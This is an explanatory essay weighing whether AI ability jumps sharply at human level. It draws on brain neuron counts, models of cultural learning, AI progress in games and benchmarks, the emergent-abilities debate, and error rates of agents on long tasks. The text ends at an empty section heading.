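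Elephants have three times as many neurons as people. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only 5.6 billion in the cortex. Chimpanzees have about 8 billion cortical neurons, and gorillas and orangutans about 9 billion. People have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. In the whole brain, people have roughly three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

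Yudkowsky and Soares mention one exception to the similarity, a more developed prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead associated with planning. Neuron counts give this exception little support. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* puts only 7.6% of human cortical neurons there, about the same share as in comparable areas of a mouse. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports a later comparison of primates that found no relative increase in prefrontal neurons in human evolution. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* calls the human brain "not extraordinary within primates" except in its total number of neurons.

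The cause of the larger number may also be simple. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites experiments on lab-grown brain tissue, in which the cells that produce neurons spent about 17.5 hours in one phase of division in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue. Small changes in how genes are switched on and off could prolong growth before birth and produce a much larger brain.

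A later paper, *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024), argues that nobody can properly justify the figure of 86 billion neurons, and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty has a limited effect on the threshold argument, because neither end of the range makes the human brain a striking exception to the primate rule. At 61 billion, people would have only two thirds of the neurons that the rule predicts, and at 99 billion they would have 6% more than it predicts.

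The figures for the cortex are more awkward because they vary so much between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each the highest individual count was at least twice the lowest. The lowest count of all, 7.2 billion, is below the estimate for chimpanzees. Some of this variation may be measurement error, although *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) reports similar results from different methods on the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee. But if much of the variation is real, some people differ from each other in cortical neurons by as much as the average person differs from a chimpanzee, without any comparable gap in what they can do. That would suggest that neuron numbers are only part of the explanation, and that Yudkowsky was right in 2013 to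 look mainly to the brain's algorithms.

### What the same hardware implies for architecture

If a human brain is an ape's brain with more neurons and some refinements, then our ancestors became human without a new kind of brain. In that case, if they crossed a threshold, they did it by scaling up and improving an existing design. If the human brain instead contains a radically new mechanism that neuron counts miss, then the argument for a threshold loses its main premise, that the change was small. Human evolution therefore can't support both parts of the escape-velocity analogy, the threshold and the need for a new architecture.

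However, the evidence does not show that every design can be scaled up to human level. By Herculano-Houzel's rule, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh 35 kg, about four times as much as the largest known brain, that of the sperm whale. She thinks a living body probably couldn't support such a brain. Like a rocket on too large a planet, the rodent design needs more and more material for each gain, until the amount becomes absurd. The primate design avoids this problem, and it was already millions of years old when the human line began. Today's AI architectures might resemble either design, and we can't tell which from the comparison with apes.

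AI Impacts gives another reason to doubt that size alone would produce a jump. If more hardware produced outsized gains for little money, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. Adding more would then produce a jump only if something else, such as a better algorithm, suddenly made additional hardware more valuable.

### Chimpanzees were not trying to reach the Moon

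Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers the best-known objection. A chimpanzee's success depends on things like finding food and getting on with other chimpanzees, and hardly at all on technology or science. So natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that had more talent for either, and a simple change that would have greatly improved that talent could go unmade for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system more useful than the last, so Christiano expects them to pick up simple improvements as they go and usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

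One defender of this view compares human evolution to a student who spends years on physics and then takes up abstract algebra. Studying physics helps the student learn algebra much faster than a beginner would, so their skill in algebra rises suddenly while their progress in physics shows nothing unusual. In the same way, human technology may have shot up while the fitness of our ancestors improved gradually.

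AI Impacts also infers that if somebody had bred animals for human-like success from the start, they should have been able to get creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse. The language models of the early 2020s were arguably like that. They wrote passable essays and computer programs but failed at many things that most adults can do.

Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can improve it in a huge number of areas at once. People can do metallurgy and nuclear physics with brains that evolved for chipping stone and outwitting other people, and natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Developers could come across a similar change in AI, and the systems just before it could be much less useful than those just after it.

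I̶t̶ is possible to accept this and still side with Christiano.

Christiano argues that people looking for usefulness should find weaker forms of a change first, if those forms exist and are worth having. But developers might also look in the wrong direction for years, miss an available improvement, and then get its whole benefit at once. One of his critics gave only a 30% chance that developers will keep finding every simple and powerful change as they go.

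### Brains or culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that without the know-how they inherit from others, people are not much more intelligent than apes. In his view, the more there was to learn from other people, the more useful it was to have a large brain that was good at learning from them, and such brains then added to the know-how. Comparisons of small children with chimpanzees fit this fairly well. The children are far better at learning from others, but the two are close in working memory and in their grasp of simple physical problems.

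If Henrich is right, AI starts from a very different position than early humans did, because language models learn accumulated culture from a large part of everything people have written. Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede this, saying that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI because AI systems had some of both from the beginning. They answer that a system might still lack one necessary ability, such as long-term memory, and improve abruptly once it gains that ability. That could happen, but we can't learn from the human case whether such an ability is missing or which one it is.

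Culture may have had a threshold of its own, and a simple model shows how. Suppose a group knows S useful skills. Each generation passes on a fraction p of them and invents new ones in proportion b to what it already knows, so the next generation has

(p + b) · S

skills. The stock grows if p + b is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Let b be 0.05. A group that passes on 94% of its skills loses 1% of its stock each generation, and after 500 generations, or about 10,000 years, it has less than 1% left. A group that passes on 96% has about 145 times what it started with. A slight improvement in how well children copy their parents is enough to make the difference.

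Apes seem to have some capacity for cultural learning. Some groups of wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and others don't, even where both have nuts and stones, and the young learn such customs from their elders. Captive chimpanzees have learned from a trained companion how to work a device that none of them had mastered in months. Primatologists still disagree about whether wild chimpanzees have improved any tool step by step over many generations. Nothing they do comes close to what humans have built up over time, which is roughly what the model predicts for a species that copies a little too inaccurately.

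Whether this supports a threshold for AI depends on why other apes didn't cross the one humans did. The critic who doubted Christiano thought two main explanations were about equally likely. Culture may become useful only once a species is already good at copying, in which case the threshold would exist whatever evolution was selecting for. Or culture may have been within reach but hard for natural selection to favour, because language is useless to the first speaker without a listener, and listeners need a reason to trust what they hear. AI developers don't face that second obstacle, so if it was the main one, the human leap is weak evidence about AI.

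### A civilization against an individual

Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that comparing the Moon landing with a chimpanzee's achievements makes the gap between human and chimpanzee brains look much larger than it is, because it compares a whole civilization with a single animal. Chimpanzees beat people at some tests of working memory. He thinks the great leap came between early and modern humans, over thousands of years of cultural change, and that early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn science as people do now.

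Vinding describes symbolic language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one, which a species can take only once. Once people have physics, they can make its predictions more accurate, but they can't go from no physics to physics again. Vinding therefore doubts that a better "brain" in a single machine would open a gap like the one between people and chimpanzees.

In 2013, Yudkowsky accepted part of this argument. He agreed that if writing and large populations explain much of human success, individual brains must explain less. But he thought culture helps only brains that can use it, and that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would still probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years.

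He also doubted that people are far past the threshold. They pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and hand over complete skills. Humanity might be 1% of the way across rather than 99%. But he acknowledged that the first 1% may matter more than all the rest. The model above partly supports this. With b at 0.05, perfect copying would raise growth from 1% to 5% a generation, which would make a great difference over centuries but would not repeat the change from decline to growth. AI could change the model's other quantities more, by inventing faster or by having generations that last months instead of decades.

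That would make a population of AI systems the proper counterpart to human civilization, and a single machine the counterpart to a single person. But early humans built a culture separate from that of other apes, and chimpanzees never shared in its results. AI systems that were slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would probably begin by adding to human knowledge, as unusually productive workers, so people would share in the results.

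### Learning that died with each generation

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope accepts that humans made a sudden leap and attributes it to culture, which preserves some of what people learn. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He estimates that if culture preserved one ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

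His figures are very rough, since nobody knows how to compare an adjustment in a brain with a change in the genes, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred. Before culture, almost all learning was lost, and the first species to save a little of it gained an enormous advantage. Individual brains could have improved gradually throughout.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They usually start each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each one uses much more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + ..., or about 11% of what the newest one uses, so even reusing all of it perfectly would help only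 a little.

Pope concludes that human evolution is no evidence for a sudden leap in AI. He still thinks a fast leap is possible if AI systems take over AI research or collect their own training data, but he expects either change to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did in humans.

AI may still lose much of what it learns between one task and the next. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and the lack of continuous learning may be holding AI back in a way that never affected humans. A model can work out a good deal during a long task, but its parameters normally stay the same afterwards, so it starts the next task without that learning. Over millions of tasks, this resembles the loss that Pope describes in animals, though it is less complete because developers can save the records and train later models on them. Nobody knows how much AI would gain from keeping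 all of this learning, but developers can find out by building systems that keep it, which is a better test than any comparison with apes.

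## Has AI capability risen smoothly through the human range?

AI's history is more direct evidence than the brains of apes. Programs have passed the best humans at many tasks, and for some of these, records going back decades can show whether progress sped up, stalled or continued as before when programs reached human level. A smooth record would count against the idea that abilities leap at that point, but it would not rule out a threshold whose effects come later, as in the cannonball example.

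### From beginner to champion

Chess has one of the longest records. The Elo system rates players by their results against each other, and a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about 91%. Beginners have around 800 points, and the human record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program of 1957 probably had about 800 points, and a program called Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. Computers therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human. (Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall.)

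Progress in computer chess hardly changed pace when programs passed the human record. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, the best program of 1984 had 1631 points, as *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* notes, and the best in July 2020 had 3558. The top rating rose by about 58 points a year up to 2006 and by about 47 points a year afterwards. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports only one notable jump in the same list, in 2008, equal to four years of ordinary progress. Around that time, the association switched to faster computers and a strong new version of Rybka appeared, and both seem to have contributed.

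Other tasks took anything from three years to about forty.

| Task | Beginner level | Champion or high professional level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Most of these dates are rough. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the end point is a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, whom it never beat, before he withdrew because of illness. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, uses a win over one strong professional and notes that the comparison depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a human can. Other tasks lack even rough dates because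 *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that people have tested the programs only against experts.

AI moved through the human range quickly in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. Five people tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. A trained annotator's error rate was 5.1%. The winning program in 2012 had an error rate of 15.3%, and a 2015 program had one of 4.5%.

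Progress slowed after 2015, and *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) also reports that gains flattened as programs approached or passed human accuracy. This flattening does not necessarily indicate a barrier at human level, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and trained humans were already within about five points of that limit. Chess ratings, which have no known upper limit, kept rising.

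Yudkowsky argues that the distance from a dull human to Einstein is tiny on any scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. If so, AI should pass through the human range almost at once, and people would see that as a leap. AI Impacts replies in *The range of human intelligence* that AI took decades to cross the human range in games, so the range must be fairly wide. But it concedes that most of its examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently.

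### How sudden was AlphaGo?

Go appears to support Yudkowsky's view. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the crossing took more than 30 years, but that the most dramatic part took about six months. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

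Just before that match, Brundage (2016) asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how much of the improvement came from better ideas. The smallest version of AlphaGo ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and was only slightly better than the leading programs before it. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors. Extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from about 2200 Elo to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than its rivals.

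Rival programs were improving quickly too. Go programmers started using deep neural networks late in 2014, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, and Facebook's program gained two or three ranks within a few months. Brundage reports that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. His prediction was off by only about a year. Brundage thinks AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of schedule, but it isn't obvious that it beat a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

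Brundage also came closer to Yudkowsky's view, concluding that humans may occupy a fairly small band of possible skill if hardware alone can carry one program from amateur to professional. This is compatible with the decades in the table. Programs crossed the band slowly while small teams worked on ordinary computers, then covered the last stretch quickly once a rich company multiplied the hardware and staff. Go programs improved suddenly when measured in years, but perhaps not relative to the effort and hardware that people put in.

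### One scale from 41 benchmarks

A game tests one skill, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, usually go out of date quickly. *Interpreting ECI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a benchmark is useful for one to three years before the best systems score close to the maximum. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

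Epoch AI builds the index from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, but enough have taken several for Epoch to work out which benchmarks are harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the rule: a model is more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark is harder if capable models do badly on it. Epoch estimates both at once by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark's scores:

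expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. A score has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

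In Epoch's tables, GPT-4 scored 125.8 points in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The figures differ slightly between editions. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Using data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The scores above imply a rate of about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

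The closest thing to a leap in this series came in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in the middle of that year, scored 130 points. About six months later, o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 12 points higher. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken about a year and a half. It is large, but far smaller than the ten years of progress at once that AI Impacts looked for in chess. The lasting change was in the index's rate of increase, which has stayed about the same since.

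This is decent evidence that general ability has risen without large jumps, though the scale is partly a product of the method. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ, where nobody can say that going from 85 to 100 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. It also suggests that the 2024 speed-up may come from how people measure AI, because they partly choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind. Different tests could change the slope, but they could hardly hide a model that suddenly did far better than its predecessors on most benchmarks at once, since any sensible method would score it much higher.

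### From half a per cent to 63 per cent

The most abrupt rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A system enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to its later recalculation. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

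The formula behind ECI suggests that progress was fairly steady, even though the rise looks very much like a threshold on a graph. On an S-shaped curve, each equal gain in capability multiplies the odds of success (the share a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong) by the same factor. Opus 4.6, the leader in March, had odds of about 1 to 200. By July the odds had risen 86-fold in four months, about threefold a month. From July to September they rose 3.9-fold in six weeks, a little less than threefold a month. On this scale, progress was about as fast in the early months, when scores were near zero, as during the later surge. Three results from two companies can't establish a law, but they show no jump in the middle.

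At Epoch AI's rate of about 15 points a year, ECI would have risen by about 7 points from March to September. A 7-point rise can take a benchmark score from 0.50% to 62.7% if the benchmark's curve is steep enough. With a curve one tenth as steep, the same rise would take a score only from 50% to 64%. ECI can therefore rise steadily while the score on one benchmark jumps. For this reason, Epoch AI expects scores on steep benchmarks to reach their maximum quickly.

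A benchmark's curve is steep when most of its questions are about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty separate systems near that level very well but give no information about the rest. A mix of easy and hard questions covers a wider range but measures each part of it less precisely. A test of one kind of ability, such as learning an unknown game, might well have a steep curve.

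Astra's overall lead was also much smaller than its puzzle scores suggest. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the company's broad Intelligence Index and scored six points above GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

The one real jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from changing the harness, the software that shows a model each screen and passes on its moves, rather than from training. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the figure to compare with other models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another of the foundation's harnesses, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. In odds, that is a rise from less than 2 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1. What people can do with models can therefore jump even when the models themselves improve smoothly.

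### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This encouraged people who expect a threshold, because if arithmetic could appear without warning, a more general ability might too.

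*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, found that most of the sudden gains on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring methods, multiple choice and exact match. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model gets each token right independently with the same probability.

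| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Steady improvement in predicting each token produces a sharp rise in correct answers when the whole answer must be right to count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, for instance by counting the edits needed to correct the model's answer, most of the jumps became gradual increases.

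The explanation is convincing within its limits, but a user doing arithmetic needs the whole answer to be correct. Similarly, a bank transfer goes to the wrong account if one of the account number's ten digits is wrong. If what people care about rises suddenly, a smooth rise in some other measure matters little to them.

By 2025 the dispute had become less sharp. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts most of Schaeffer's case but makes the objection just given. It adds that researchers may be choosing the smooth measure in hindsight, when they know where to look because they have seen the sudden gain. Some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, have no obvious smooth measure. The report also cites a 2024 study by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, who could predict many of the supposedly emergent abilities. Earlier graphs had often covered an enormous range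 of model sizes with only about five models, and a smooth curve looks like a step if there are too few points on the steep part.

Most of the sudden gains that remain are smaller than 50 percentage points, according to the DeepMind report, and very few go from chance to above 90%. Two exceptions are GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had picked because models performed strangely on it. In both cases, the new model used at least roughly ten times as much computing power as the one before, so nobody saw how a model in between would have performed.

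### Many small jumps can make a smooth curve

Overall progress can be smooth even if each skill arrives suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues explained how in their 2023 paper *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their model, a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, each of which it either has or lacks. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and the network learns the most useful first.

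Suppose the second most useful piece matters a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. A network that has learned the first 10 pieces still fails in about 5.8% of cases. With 100 pieces it fails in 0.6%, and with 1,000 pieces in 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in the number of pieces learned cuts failures about tenfold, so the overall failure rate falls regularly. But on a test that needs only piece number 500, the network fails completely until it learns that piece, and then succeeds completely.

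In this way, Wei and Schaeffer could both be partly right. Some abilities may arrive all at once, but a broad average such as Legg and Hutter's scale would hide the jumps. The average stays smooth only if no single piece matters too much. If one piece made thousands of others easy to learn, the average would jump too. The smooth record so far suggests that networks either haven't learned such a piece yet or learned it so early that nobody noticed.

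### DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

The safety plans in DeepMind's report rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability rises fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. If this is right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next, so they needn't prepare for every possible ability at once.

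The assumption is about inputs and deliberately leaves out time, so it would still hold if AI took over research and multiplied the effort behind it, which could make ability rise sharply within months. AlphaGo is a small-scale example of the same pattern. The assumption also allows surprises that are fairly small, rare and confined to narrow skills. A model that suddenly becomes good at one skill will usually still fail at real projects because it is bad at another skill they require.

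DeepMind's general argument is that a breakthrough on one problem shouldn't move overall AI progress very far, because thousands of researchers are working on many separate problems. If AI needs solutions to all of these problems, solving one exposes the next as the bottleneck. If the solutions can replace each other, overall progress is a sum of many partly independent contributions, and such a sum varies less than its parts. The report also cites AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare in the history of technology.

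Measurements also suggest that AI capability rises smoothly with computing power. Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that needed a twentieth of the computing power. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors explain most of the differences between models on eight standard benchmarks. The first factor, which resembles general competence, rises smoothly as computing power grows 100,000-fold. David Owen found that total scores on broad benchmarks are predictable across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points.

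The computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Over that time, an error within Owen's 20-point margin could be the difference between a system that fails half the time and one that people can mostly rely on. Total scores are predictable in the sense that they don't go from nothing to everything without warning, but smaller unpleasant surprises are still possible.

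The report also acknowledges that most studies vary only the size of the model. New prompts, tools or short extra training can add considerable ability with little compute, and people outside the company may discover them after release. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate this. A new training technique within the present paradigm could also suddenly raise capability above the old trend, which DeepMind considers unlikely but doesn't rule out. The report says that a wholly new paradigm would require fundamentally reconsidering its approach to safety. The case for continuity is thus stronger for the kind of progress seen in recent years than for the new kind of machine that Brooks and Byrnes have in mind.

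The most interesting of DeepMind's examples is chain-of-thought prompting, where users ask a model to write out its reasoning. This doesn't help small models but helps large ones a lot, so there is a threshold of a sort. But results with written reasoning improve smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is just the size above which they are better than results without it, which also follow a smooth curve.

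### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

If AI has reached human level, a threshold there should already be showing. In September 2026 people could not agree whether it had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, gives the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A tester quoted on the page says that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. The Next Web pointed out that the 99.9% came from the harness, and the ARC Prize Foundation stated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Expansión ran an article under the headline "AGI has arrived", which also reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this. (OpenAI has moved on in the meantime: Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a newer release, GPT-6.2 Astra.)

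Better tests would settle only part of this dispute, because the two sides can accept every score and still disagree about what counts as human-level. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that makes some of the choices in such a definition explicit. It has five levels above "No AI" and rates narrow systems separately from general ones.

| Level | Performance |
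|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a level 5 narrow system. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it across a wide range of non-physical tasks. DeepMind's safety plans address level 4, whereas the median-human AGI of Genewein and colleagues would be around level 1 or 2. Two people could therefore agree on everything Astra can do and still differ by three levels on what AGI requires.

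A single level can still hide an uneven set of skills. A 2026 framework from Google DeepMind is meant to address this by dividing general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would test a system on each faculty and compare its results with those of a broad sample of adults, producing a ten-part profile. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer must still decide how much a failure in one faculty matters.

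Current systems' abilities are very uneven. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds Epoch's index with four separate scales and compares models with groups of people on three of them. On scientific knowledge, models have passed every group, though this may reflect how much they remember more than their ability to do science. On agentic work, where a system carries out a task over many steps, the best models were reaching the level of skilled generalists in the summer of 2026. On fluid intelligence, models have probably passed average people, but experts are still ahead. If the trend stays linear, AI will pass the top human groups on fluid intelligence in 2027 and 2028. Those dates are uncertain because four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups differently, which moved the crossing dates by months or years.

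Astra's results are similarly uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. It fails more than a quarter of these tasks but solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, a combination that no human professional has.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the common picture of a single line from narrow AI up to human level and beyond. A chess program sits below people on that line, although it beats all of them at chess, because it is far behind on nearly everything else. The line works well enough for a chess program, but badly for a system as uneven as Astra.

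Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the supplement to their book, they reply that the same is true of animal intelligence, yet humans still far outclass chimpanzees. That is a fair reply to the claim that uneven skills make a large gap impossible, but it doesn't place the gap at human level, because AI reaches that level at different times in different skills. AI passed the best humans at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017, and on the estimates above it will pass the top groups in fluid intelligence only in 2027 or 2028. A critical point for self-improvement would depend mainly on the skills that AI research needs, which AI may acquire at yet another time.

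## How could a small improvement cause a large change in what AI can do?

A small gain in ability can have large effects even if AI never improves itself. Mistakes add up over a long task, so a system that makes slightly fewer of them can get much further. Some methods of correcting mistakes work only above a certain accuracy. A system may also be nearly useless until it gains one last ability. In each case, the underlying skill can rise as smoothly as the Epoch Capabilities Index has.

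### Small errors in long tasks

A long task in which a single mistake ruins the result works like the ten-token answers under exact match. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. The number of steps it completes half the time is therefore

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of finishing a 500-step job |
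|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | practically 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

Raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point takes the 500-step job from almost certain failure to fairly likely success. Someone who looked only at the first column would miss this and think progress was running out.

When errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length H whatever the starting point, so no particular accuracy is special. The change looks sudden only to someone who needs a job of a particular length done.

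Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how far language models get when they need neither knowledge nor a plan. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99, then named words from the list for the model to look up and add to a running total. When the models could reason before answering, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words in one go with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step had the same independent chance of being right, those results would mean accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then explain an 18-fold difference in length.

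The formula doesn't hold exactly, though. In another version, smaller models received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first. The best of them was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied how many of a model's earlier answers were wrong in the record it was given. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Larger models without reasoning had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. So a model's early mistakes can make later ones more likely, and a change in training can remove much of the problem. However, keeping a running total is a very artificial task, and in real work a model can often go back and fix a mistake.

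### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

METR, a research organisation, gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reanalysed the results on 170 tasks. He found that a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need fits the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. If an agent's half-life is one day of human work, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

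The model predicts that an agent can do tasks only about a third as long if it has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to be about 70 times shorter than at 50%.

People's success rate fell more slowly. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would mean 6% succeeding at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the graph may mix people of different ability.

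In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis in which every agent's failure rate falls during a task, and people's falls faster. He also warned that two curves fit the data about equally well but give estimates that differ 20-fold for the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability.

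However, Zhao showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the evidence that the failure rate falls during a task is weak. Suppose an agent finds half of all tasks hard and half easy, with a constant failure rate on each kind. It fails most of the hard tasks even when they are short, so nearly all its successes on longer tasks are on easy ones. Its overall success rate therefore declines slowly as tasks get longer, which makes the failure rate seem to fall during a task even though it is constant.

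Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding twice is easier than succeeding once at the longer task, and if it falls, succeeding twice is harder. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with a clearly falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the test suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. But results from the newer release were less clear, and long tasks may be harder for AI than the time humans take on them suggests. Settling the question would take experiments that test the same task at several lengths.

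### Majority votes and the line at one half

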